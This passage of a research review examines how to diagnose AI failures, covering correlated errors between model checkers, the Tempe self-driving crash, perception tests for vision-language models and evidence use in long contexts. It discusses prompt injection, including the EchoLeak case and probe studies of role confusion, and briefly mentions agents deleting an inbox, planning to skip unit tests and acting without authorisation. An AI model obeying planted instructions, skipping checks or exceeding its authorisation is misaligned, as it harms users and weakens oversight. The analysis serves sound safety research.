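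The scaffolding clearly failed to filter the malicious text or block the harmful output. What happened in Copilot's model is less clear. It may have misclassified the attacker's command as the user's, a form of input misperception, or identified it as coming from outside and followed it anyway, a failure of decision-making. Public accounts of EchoLeak fit both explanations. Clearer labels on outside text might fix the first problem but would do little if the model had already identified the source correctly. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning to decide between the two explanations.

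### What reliability engineers have adapted

Reliability engineers study how often equipment fails and why. One of their standard tools is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they list the ways a system can fail, together with causes, warning signs and controls. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose a version for AI with four levels:

1. Technical components, such as a model that makes a wrong prediction.
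2. The agent's operating loop, such as skipping a check or relying on out-of-date memory.
3. The agent's conduct, such as acting without authorisation.
4. The network of agents and its governance, such as losing information when one agent hands work to another.

For out-of-date memory, their table lists storage that never discards anything as a cause, repeated use of old information as a warning sign, and expiry or deletion as controls. The analysis also covers failures with no single faulty part. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

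These levels show an engineer which part of the system to examine, but not where in the model a failure originated. Pan and colleagues place two incidents mainly at the first level. An Air Canada chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares, and a Deloitte report for the Australian government contained references that did not exist. The chatbot may have had the correct policy and misapplied it, or it may never have had the policy, but the failure is classified at the same level in both cases.

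Their third level changes the idea of a violation. An agent commits a conduct failure when its actions fall outside what it was authorised to do, whatever it "knew". This makes the category much easier to apply, and it suits a system that just blocks unauthorised actions. But it also groups Yue's inbox with the plan to skip unit tests. The first may have come from a lost instruction, while the second was in the agent's written strategy, so anyone choosing a repair would have to separate them again.

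Other standard methods need new definitions. A repair may mean retraining the model or tightening its permissions. A failure rate needs a measure of use, such as miles, hours of work or tool calls. Pan and colleagues analyse 479 occasions between 2017 and 2019 when self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. They can estimate a trend per mile because the companies recorded mileage. Cruise and Pony AI improved, but Waymo's apparent improvement was indistinguishable from no change once the analysis allowed for extra variation in the counts. Reports of agent incidents rarely include the number of tasks attempted, so Pan and colleagues use them only to list causes, not to calculate rates.

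### A second copy is a weak check

Safety-critical work often relies on a second person to catch the first one's errors. If each errs 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both will fail in one of every 10,000 cases. Nuclear analysts have long known that this estimate is too low, because two operators may share a procedure, a display or a misunderstanding.

The standard correction comes from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Guttmann and Swain, in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out in 1983. It has five levels of dependence between one action and the next. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine them into one formula. If k is the second person's ordinary error rate and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1, then

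P(second fails, given that the first failed) = a + (1 − a)k.

Multiplying the result by the first person's error rate gives the chance that both fail. With an error rate of 0.01 for each:

| Dependence | a | Second fails if the first has | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | 1/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

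An independent checker reduces undetected errors by a factor of 100, a highly dependent one only halves them, and a completely dependent one catches none.

The five values of *a* never had a documented basis, and the handbook recommended revising them. Yang and Park estimated *a* at about 0.2 to 1 for eight pairs of actions by student operators on a reactor simulator. These estimates are rough because each pair had only 12 to 16 trials.

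The same formula works for AI checkers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that two models accept the same false claim in terms of their error rates and the correlation between their errors, ρ. When both have the same error rate p, their equation becomes

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

Dividing by p gives ρ + (1 − ρ)p, which is the THERP formula with ρ in place of a. A measured error correlation can therefore be placed directly on the THERP scale, at least for models with equal error rates.

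The failures of two copies of one model can be almost completely correlated. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) had one agent hand its work to another across 18,000 tasks. When both agents ran the same small Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed, and the correlation was 0.916. Using two different models lowered the dependence, but choosing the second model from a different company did not lower it further.

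This experiment probably overstates how much copies share, because the second agent worked from the first one's output and could inherit its errors. In a side experiment with a much stronger first agent, the second agent's failure rate fell from 37% to 6%. Agents in the main runs also failed more than a third of the time, so the correlation might differ for agents that rarely fail.

Gorbett and colleagues avoided the problem of inherited errors by having 15 models judge the same fixed claims separately. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that extract a verdict from a model's activations. With one type of probe, errors correlated at 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between families. Both values lie between moderate and high dependence. At these correlations, two models that each had a 1% error rate would both be wrong in about 0.37% of cases if they came from the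 same family and 0.27% if they didn't, roughly 37 and 27 times the rate for independent errors.

Yet pairing models from different families barely reduced shared errors in the study, from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, and with another type of probe they rose slightly. The models made so many errors that plenty would have coincided by chance. At an error rate of 1%, almost all joint failures come from correlation rather than chance, so a less correlated checker could matter more. This assumes more accurate models have the same correlations, but other evidence suggests theirs might be higher. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that more accurate ones had more similar errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance.

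Direct comparisons with people are scarce. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research on different questions, but the gap is large.

Combining the answers of several models corrects fewer errors than one might hope. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which looks like a shared rule-based mistake. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Giving weaker models an equal vote presumably explains part of the gap.

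Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole panel fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 maths problems, and all 67 missed the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Some of the excess may come from errors in the answer key, which would make every model look wrong. Shared failures matter for engineering because a cause common to three voting agents makes all three fail together, and adding more agents cannot make the system more reliable than the rule that combines their votes (*More Agents, More Reliable?*, 2026).

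Shared errors are hard to spot because two checkers that make the same error agree with each other. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial test that needs no answer key. They gave each model pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, the test misses the error because their answers are as consistent as correct ones.

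A manager can make two human checkers less dependent on each other by giving the second one separate instruments and withholding the first one's conclusion. Separate context windows also reduce dependence between two copies of a model, but the copies still have identical weights, the numbers fixed by training. Guillemot's agent had started a fresh copy of itself to review the deletion script, and these results call that kind of check into question.

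### Models are easier to experiment on

Identical copies of a model are weak checkers of each other's work, but they are useful in experiments. A researcher can edit the situation in which a model failed and replay it as many times as needed. No run affects the next, provided the researcher also resets the files and any stored memory. By contrast, investigators could not send the Welsh bus driver back to the bridge with no memory of the crash to see what he would have done with a height warning on the dashboard.

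Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 6,000 tasks for each main combination of models, while Yang and Park had at most 16 trials for each pair of actions. Yang and Park used students because professional operators rarely made errors on the simplified simulator. Repeating a task also lets researchers measure a failure rate, whereas an accident provides only one outcome. This matters because a model can respond differently to the same input.

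An investigator could test Yue's explanation for the inbox deletion by restarting the agent many times from just after the compaction, on a copy of the inbox, both with the original summary and with the missing instruction restored. If the deletions stopped only when the instruction was present, its loss would be the likely cause. The investigator would need the exact model version, its settings, the scaffolding and everything the model had received. If the developer has withdrawn that version, a replay on its successor would show only how the successor behaves.

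## How can one tell that a system misread its input?

A misreading is easiest to detect when the system has separate stages and logs each one's output. An Uber test car had such a log when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The car was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel, and the woman was away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

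### The Tempe crash, stage by stage

Uber's software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It then classified each object, predicted its path, and steered or braked if that path crossed the car's own. The log shows how the output of each stage changed:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
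| 5.6 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown | switches between stationary and next lane | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | none |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around it |
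| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | recognises an emergency, holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |

The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but its software failed to classify her correctly. It never labelled her a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

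The changing labels then made the path prediction unreliable, because whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and started again from the new label. It several times threw away its measurements of the woman's movement towards the car's lane. The wrong label was an input misperception, but discarding the positions is closer to ignored evidence. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, a correct path prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have left the car just enough room to stop within its own braking limits, even if the label had still been "bicycle".

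Braking failed for a different reason. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms and relied on the operator to take over. The operator had been looking down towards a phone. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors.

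Uber later changed each of these stages. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing mid-block, and no longer held back the brakes. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation tested all the changes together, so it doesn't show which of them would have been enough.

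### Replacing the image with words

Suppose a single network had turned the camera images directly into steering and braking. Investigators would have the images and the car's movements, but no label and no predicted path. A late slowdown could mean that the network never detected the woman, or that it detected her but predicted she would stay where she was. Investigators might be able to tell which from the network's activations, but only if someone found a reliable way to interpret them.

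Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, pose the same problem. To find the source of an error, researchers use a substitution test, in which they replace the image with a correct description in words and ask the question again. If the model now answers correctly, they count the original error as perceptual. If it still fails, they suspect its reasoning or knowledge.

*Perception or Reasoning?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from economics. The model Qwen3-VL-4B had to read a country's output from a graph, at the point where the supply and demand curves cross. It put the crossing at 500 and answered 500. GPT-5.6 Luna, a stronger model, then described the graph without seeing the question, and its description had both curves passing through a point at 400. Given that description, Qwen produced the correct answer, 400.

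### How many errors are perceptual?

Early estimates came from people who read a model's wrong answers and labelled each one. *MMMU* (2023), a set of university-level questions with images, classifies 150 errors by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of that year, as 35% perceptual errors and 29% lack of knowledge, with the rest in other categories. If the model misread an image because it lacked expertise, the error counted as lack of knowledge, so a different rule would have changed the percentages. They also depend on the choice of questions. For the same model, *CMMMU* (2024), a Chinese counterpart, reports 26% perceptual errors and *MMT-Bench* (2024) reports 51%.

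These figures are out of date, and recent models fail differently. In *MMGist* (2026), 22.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were perceptual and 41.5% were reasoning failures. Misreadings can also go unnoticed when the answer is right. *Do You See Me* (2025) found visual errors in the reasoning behind 29% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correct answers.

The strongest claims that failures arise in perception concern abstract visual puzzles. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Many researchers treat ARC as a test of reasoning, but Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, suspected that models often fail because they misread the grids. They had a model describe each image separately, so that no description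 could reveal the rule, and then solve the puzzle with the descriptions added.

| Puzzle set | Solver | Images only | With its own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8% | 20% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

When GPT-4o wrote the descriptions for the much weaker LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA's score on ACRE rose to 82.5%, not far below the 93% GPT-4o scored from the images alone. This is good evidence that poor vision was limiting LLaVA's performance on that set.

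Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and attributed about 80% of failures to perception. That figure is probably too high, because they assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. If a model misread a grid and would also have missed the rule, the failure counts only as perceptual. In their sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, adding descriptions cut perceptual errors from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, so the models apparently had both problems on some puzzles. The models are also old by now.

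In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) took a different approach, training a vision network from scratch on ARC alone. It reached 60.4% on the first version of the benchmark, close to average human performance. This result supports the general idea by showing that a system can do well by treating the puzzles as images, but it doesn't show why language models fail on them.

### Many errors have more than one cure

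Yang and colleagues ran the substitution test in both directions, on four models and 17 benchmarks. In one direction, the tested model received a description from a stronger model. In the other, the stronger model answered from the tested model's description. If the stronger model succeeded, the tested model had evidently extracted enough from the image but failed to reason from it.

The better descriptions fixed 43 to 48% of errors on average, depending on the model, and the stronger reasoner fixed 33 to 43%. Which helped more could differ between models even on the same benchmark, so the benchmark alone doesn't reliably show what limits a particular model. On MME, a mix of visual and reasoning tasks, the descriptions fixed 79% of Gemma-3-27B's errors and the stronger reasoner fixed 51%. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the figures were 55% and 70%.

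The two groups of errors also overlap. If P is the set of errors that descriptions fix and R is the set that a stronger reasoner fixes, the overlap as a share of all fixable errors is

|P ∩ R| / |P ∪ R| = |P| / |P ∪ R| + |R| / |P ∪ R| − 1.

For Qwen3-VL-2B, the averages in the paper give an overlap of 0.76 + 0.68 − 1 = 0.44, and the overlap for the other three models is about 0.4. So for roughly two in five of the fixable errors, either fix worked on its own. A one-way substitution test would count all of these as perceptual, even though the model's own description held enough information for a better reasoner. Luck may inflate both groups, because an error counted as fixed if any of several attempts succeeded, and many of the questions were multiple choice.

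### A description can do some of the reasoning

The main weakness of the substitution test is that a model may find it easier to reason from words than from an image, even when it saw the image correctly. In the economics example, the description gave the coordinates of a point on both curves, which contained the answer. The test would have counted that error as perceptual even if Qwen had seen the curves clearly and only failed to work out where they met.

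Text that helps a model answer without understanding the image is hard to avoid. In *DISSECT*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 12,000 chemistry and biology questions and had people add labels to the images to remove any visual ambiguity. One of their examples asks which chamber of the heart receives deoxygenated blood. The added label identifies the right atrium as receiving blood from the venae cavae, the large veins that return deoxygenated blood to the heart. A model could answer from the label with little understanding of the diagram.

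The format can also change how much a model reasons. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) presented the same problems as text and as pictures of text. On school maths problems, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 617 characters when given text but only 32 when given a picture. If an error disappears when the picture is replaced with text, the model may therefore have skipped the working rather than misread the words.

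The simplest control is to have someone write the description without seeing the question, as Yang and colleagues did. The writer then can't tailor the description to the answer, though it can still help too much, as the economics example shows. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) separates 390 descriptions written this way from 110 that the researchers repaired with the question in view, and reports the difference between image and text for each group.

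Another control uses the model's own description, which adds no outside information about the image. Kukreja and colleagues compared this with human labels, and with simply asking the model to reason step by step from the original image. These are some of their chemistry scores:

| Model | Image | Image, step by step | Own description, no image | Image with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 74.6% | 72.0% | 79.1% |
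| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 63.8% | 65.9% | 69.4% | 75.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 62.4% | 64.7% | 68.9% | 74.6% |

Human labels raised GPT-5's score by 7.9 points, a gain that would normally be attributed to correcting poor perception. But step-by-step reasoning alone raised the score by 3.4 points with the image unchanged. The two open models gained about half as much from their own descriptions as from human labels, so much of the gain from labels need not come from correcting perception errors. Kukreja and colleagues conclude that these models extract visual information and then fail to use it, which would make those errors cases of ignored evidence.

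Yang and colleagues found no such benefit. Their models did slightly worse from their own descriptions than from the images, by 0.1 to 3.4 points on average. The two studies used different models, questions and procedures. Kukreja's models, unlike Yang's, were given the question before they wrote the description, and may have started solving the problem as they wrote.

A hint can also help by narrowing the choice of answers. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) included a control condition that gave models two candidate labels for the stage of a process, without describing the process. On one group of tasks, this alone raised accuracy by 29.3 points. The description added at least another 21 points in each of the four main task groups, so it carried useful information too. Without the control, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from the description.

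Researchers can also check for misreading without using words, by improving the image. *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave a model crops that people had chosen to make the relevant object visible, and the model still got 32% of the questions wrong. In one case, it counted three structures where the crop clearly showed four. A model can misperceive an object even when it is visible, so not all of the remaining errors are failures of reasoning.

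The most informative design tests perception and reasoning separately, then together. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) tests a model with simple questions about an image, a text version of the problem, and then the full task. If the model passes the first two tests but fails the third, the failure goes in its own category instead of being classed as an error of perception or reasoning. The drawback is that this takes three tests per problem.

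### Letters inside tokens

Models can misread text too. A language model receives text as tokens, which are common chunks of letters that the software converts to numbers. It might receive "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as ten separate letters. This is the usual explanation for why models miscount letters. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) found that GPT-4o often failed to count the r's in a set of 7,790 words. In *StochasTok*, Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) varied how the software split the same word during training. Their models became substantially better at counting letters, which suggests that the splitting contributes to the problem.

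But splitting a word into tokens doesn't destroy the information. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of r's in a word is the sum of the r's in its tokens, here 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. A model that had learned the spelling of every token could add them up.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studied open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters that were close to guessing on a letter-counting task. In most layers, probes could still recover the correct count from the activations at the end of the word more than 80% of the time, including when the model went on to answer wrongly. The last layers then shifted probability towards a wrong answer, such as a default of "1". If the model could have used the information that the probes recovered, the error began after it had read the word.

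Larger models count much further, but how far they count still depends on how the text is written. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Claude Fable 5 counted items in a list almost perfectly up to 317 and then failed abruptly. One frontier model could count up to 89 copies of the letter "a" when they were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). The arithmetic was the same in both lists, so the difference must come from how the model processes the text. This substitution test uses no images and needs no description that might give away the answer.

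### Mistaking who wrote a passage

A model can read every word correctly and still be wrong about where the words came from. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma-3-12B received a photograph of a couple eating on a train and an unrelated caption about a yellow bus. It normally kept the two apart. When the researchers altered the markers that separate image from text, it gave the caption's content when asked about the image, and vice versa.

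Mistakes about source matter for security. Chat software marks each passage as coming from the developer, the user, an outside tool or the model itself. The model is supposed to obey the user but treat a web page only as information. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in outside content and the model follows them. As with EchoLeak, the output doesn't show whether the model mistook the source or recognised it and obeyed anyway.

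In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined models' activations for signs that the models had mistaken the source of a text. They trained probes to distinguish source markers, using identical passages under each marker so that the probes could not rely on the wording. They then marked real user messages as tool output. In four models, the probes still gave a probability of 76 to 88% that the text came from the user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool. The models' internal representation of the source evidently depended more on how the text sounded than on its marker.

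This confusion also predicted whether an attack would succeed. In 1,000 simulated injections against an agent, 2% succeeded when the probes showed the least confusion and 70% when they showed the most. In a separate set of attacks, the researchers reworded the planted text so that it kept its argument but no longer resembled a trusted source, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The rewording is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the cue themselves. Together, these results make it plausible that many injections work because the model mistakes their source. But the correct marker could still be somewhere in the activations where the probes missed it, in which case the model had the evidence and didn't use it.

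In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a more pessimistic account, David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It argues that a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token. Ye and colleagues found that models do learn to distinguish between sources, but unreliably and in a way that outsiders can influence. David C doubts that developers will ever fully solve the problem and advises them to limit what a system can do while it handles untrusted text, a precaution that helps wherever the failure arises.

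## How can one tell that a system had the evidence and did not use it?

A model can receive the right information and still answer as if it had not. Suppose someone gives an assistant an 80-page lease and asks how much notice the tenant must give. Clause 41 says 60 days, but the assistant answers 30. This could happen in four ways:

| Case | What happened to clause 41 | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
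| Never in the context | The software passed on only the first 50 pages | Read what the model received |
| Not picked up | The clause had no influence among 80 pages of text | Give the model the clause alone |
| Lost to training | The model registered 60 days, but most leases it saw in training said 30 | Ask without the lease and see whether it answers 30 |
| Weighed with a bias | The model had already told the tenant 30 days, and explained the clause away | Ask again without the earlier answer |

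If the clause never reached the model, the model did not ignore it. In the other three cases the model did ignore the evidence, provided it can read the clause when given nothing else.

### Was there enough in the context?

Many assistants search a collection of documents and put only the passages they find into the context window. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. An investigator should first check whether those passages were enough to answer the question.

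Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if its information supports a plausible answer. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the sentence "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. An investigator can apply this definition without knowing the correct answer. But a context containing a wrong answer can also be sufficient, and a model that repeats that answer has not ignored its evidence.

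Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the definition, and it matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. In one set of questions that require combining several facts, it classified 55.4% of the contexts as insufficient. When the context is insufficient, a wrong answer is no evidence that the model ignored anything. But the models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, also made mistakes when the context was sufficient, and better searching would not have fixed those. In such cases, they usually gave a wrong answer more often than they declined to answer.

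Correct answers can also mislead an investigator, because a model may not have got them from the evidence. The stronger models were right 35 to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient, partly because they had learned the answer in training and partly because some questions were easy to guess. To find out whether a model used its evidence, the investigator has to remove or change that evidence.

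### Deleting and altering the evidence

The effect of a piece of evidence is the difference it makes to the probability of an answer:

effect = P(answer | question and evidence) − P(answer | question without the evidence).

Suppose the model gives "60 days" a probability of 5% when clause 41 is missing and 35% when it is present, while "30 days" falls from 90% to 60%. The model still answers "30 days", but the clause raised the probability of "60 days" by 30 percentage points, so the model picked it up and something else outweighed it. If the effect were close to zero, the clause probably had no influence on the answer. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) makes the same comparison for images by replacing the numbers that represent the image with zeros and measuring how the probability of each word changes.

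Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, applies the idea to whole sets of questions. The same model answers the same questions with no evidence, with the full documents, and with only the relevant passages. If S is the score in each condition, the share of the possible benefit that the model recovers from the full documents is

(S_full − S_none) / (S_isolated − S_none).

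For example, suppose two systems both score 0.60 with the full documents and 0.90 with the isolated passages, but with no evidence the first scores 0.10 and the second 0.50. With the full documents, the first system has recovered 0.50 of a possible 0.80, or about 63%, while the second has recovered 0.10 of a possible 0.40, or 25%. Comparing only their full-document scores would miss this difference.

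Xia tested five open models. On artificial tasks, evidence helped the models less when it was part of a long input than when they received it alone. On more realistic questions, the models did better with full documents than with the excerpts a search had retrieved, so the searches had probably left out something useful. The ratio of the benefit from the long input to the benefit from the isolated passages is meaningless if the isolated passages don't help, and Xia does not claim that the ratio identifies the computation behind any single answer.

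An investigator can also edit the evidence instead of deleting it, for example by changing clause 41 to 90 days, and check whether the answer changes to match. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) does this with classic visual illusions, which probably appear many times in the models' training data. Many models kept their answer even when an edit to the picture had made it wrong. The test also needs edits that should not affect the answer, because a model that changes its answer after any edit is not using the evidence properly either.

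### Long inputs

Models most often miss evidence in long inputs. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents, using contexts of about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All but one did worse with the longer context, and the exception scored under 30% at both lengths. Llama 4 Maverick's score fell by 22.6 percentage points.

Questions about longer documents may also be harder, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) controls for that by adding irrelevant text while keeping the question and the evidence the same. It also cites earlier findings that accuracy can fall with length even when a search has retrieved exactly the right evidence.

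Errors that depend on where the evidence appears in the input can also be a sign. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model built to choose among fixed options. It divided the input into five equal parts and recorded which one held the sentence with the answer. All three models were least accurate when that sentence was near the middle. They could often use the same kind of sentence elsewhere in the input, so their errors in the middle look like failures to find it.

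The difficulty of a long-context task depends on more than length. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), models such as GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 did well on several simple tasks with about 128,000 tokens of context, but their scores fell sharply as the tasks became harder. A model that can find one clause in a long lease may still fail when it has to combine information from five clauses.

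Agents also do worse when their context is long. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a study in which web agents succeeded on 40 to 50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% of the same tasks when they came inside a longer history. The relevant information was still in the context window, so compaction had not deleted it. However, an agent with a long history also has more of its own mistakes to build on, so we can't tell from the success rate alone whether it failed to use the information or was misled by earlier errors.

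### Evidence that contradicts training or an earlier answer

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested what happens when a document contradicts what a model learned in training. Five models answered 450 factual questions, then answered them again after reading a sentence with a false answer, such as the wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

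In another condition, where the conversation already contained the model's own answer when the false sentence appeared, the rates fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. The false sentence was also less effective against well-known facts. Llama 4 Maverick followed it on 84.6% of questions about obscure subjects but only 53.8% of those about popular ones.

Because the added sentences were false, a model that did not follow them was often right, but the same behavior would do harm if the document were correct and the training out of date. The instructions matter too. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the document in only 6 to 71% of cases, depending on the model. An investigator must therefore establish which source the task called for before concluding that a model ignored evidence. In the lease case, the user plainly wanted to know what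 the document said.

Earlier studies seemed to contradict each other. In one from 2021, models answered from their training about 47% of the time, while in one from 2024 they followed the document about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to how convincingly the researchers altered the documents. The 2021 study only swapped names, so the rest of each passage still fitted the original answer. A test that changes clause 41 to 90 days should therefore also change every other passage of the lease that mentions the notice period.

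Claude's drop from 99.1% to 85.1% may reflect biased weighing, with the model giving the same sentence less weight after it had committed to an answer. But the second prompt also said that a new source disagreed, and that warning alone could have made the model more cautious. A better test would keep the wording the same and vary only whether the earlier answer was there. That would help identify biased reasoning, which also matters in the 2026 incidents in which models attacked real systems.

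### Finding the evidence inside the model

If deleting the evidence does not change the answer, the system may have lost the evidence anywhere between the input and the output. Researchers can look for it in the activations of an open model. Most of this work is on vision-language models, in which a vision encoder turns the image into numbers and passes them to a language model.

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared vision-language models with their own visual encoders on six visual tasks, including judging depth and matching points between images. The models often did little better than chance on tasks that a direct readout of the encoder could solve. The paper considers three explanations. Loss of visual information inside the model seems unlikely, because probes at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder. Badly worded questions seem to explain little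 of the gap, because tuning the prompt improved results only slightly. The third explanation, that the language model makes poor use of the visual information, fitted best, because retraining the language model improved results more than retraining any other part.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, studied attention, the mechanism by which each position in the network draws information from other positions. In images where people had marked the region containing the answer, the model's deeper layers drew more on that region than on the rest, even when the model answered wrongly. Several families of models answered more accurately when the researchers highlighted the regions those layers had attended to. Attention alone is weaker evidence than a probe, though, because a model can draw on the right part of an image and still misread what is there.

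In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how many errors involve unused evidence. They asked two small models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. When a model was wrong, they used probes to check whether its activations still encoded both the object and the correct attribute. The activations encoded both in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

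Probes make mistakes, so the researchers also calculated a lower bound. Let q be the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence, and q′ the same share after they add noise to the object. They assume that the probe comes up empty at least as often when the evidence is truly absent as when it is merely noisy. If the evidence is truly absent in a share m of errors, then q must be at least m × q′, so m is at most q/q′. The share of errors with unused evidence is therefore at least

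1 − q/q′.

This gives lower bounds of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The bounds depend on the assumption about the probe, and they cover simple questions about single objects.

Veikherman and colleagues then strengthened the models' attention to the object in question. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found the evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, but about three-quarters of the supposedly fixable errors remained.

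### Hidden knowledge

The unused evidence can also be something the model learned in training. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separated errors due to ignorance from errors made despite knowledge. The researchers counted a fact as known if a model gave the right answer in all six attempts, and as unknown if it never did. They then changed the prompt, sometimes only by adding a request for factual answers. With the changed prompts, the three small models they tested got 4 to 24% of the known facts wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

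Adding an instruction to be accurate despite any problems in the text corrected 9 to 51% of errors on known facts but at most 3.2% of errors on unknown ones. Part of this difference comes from the definition of "unknown", because a fact counted as unknown only if the model had failed every time.

A model may also hold a fact that it almost never produces. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures knowledge by pairing each correct answer to a question with each incorrect one and counting how often a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. It defines a model as having hidden knowledge if a score based on the model's activations ranks answers better than any score based on its output probabilities.

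One question asks who makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, although B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B's most likely answer was "BMW", with a probability of about 76%. Two correct and four incorrect answers were compared, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. When the answers were scored by how likely the model was to produce them, the correct answer scored higher in three of the eight pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true raised this to five, and a probe ranked all eight pairs correctly.

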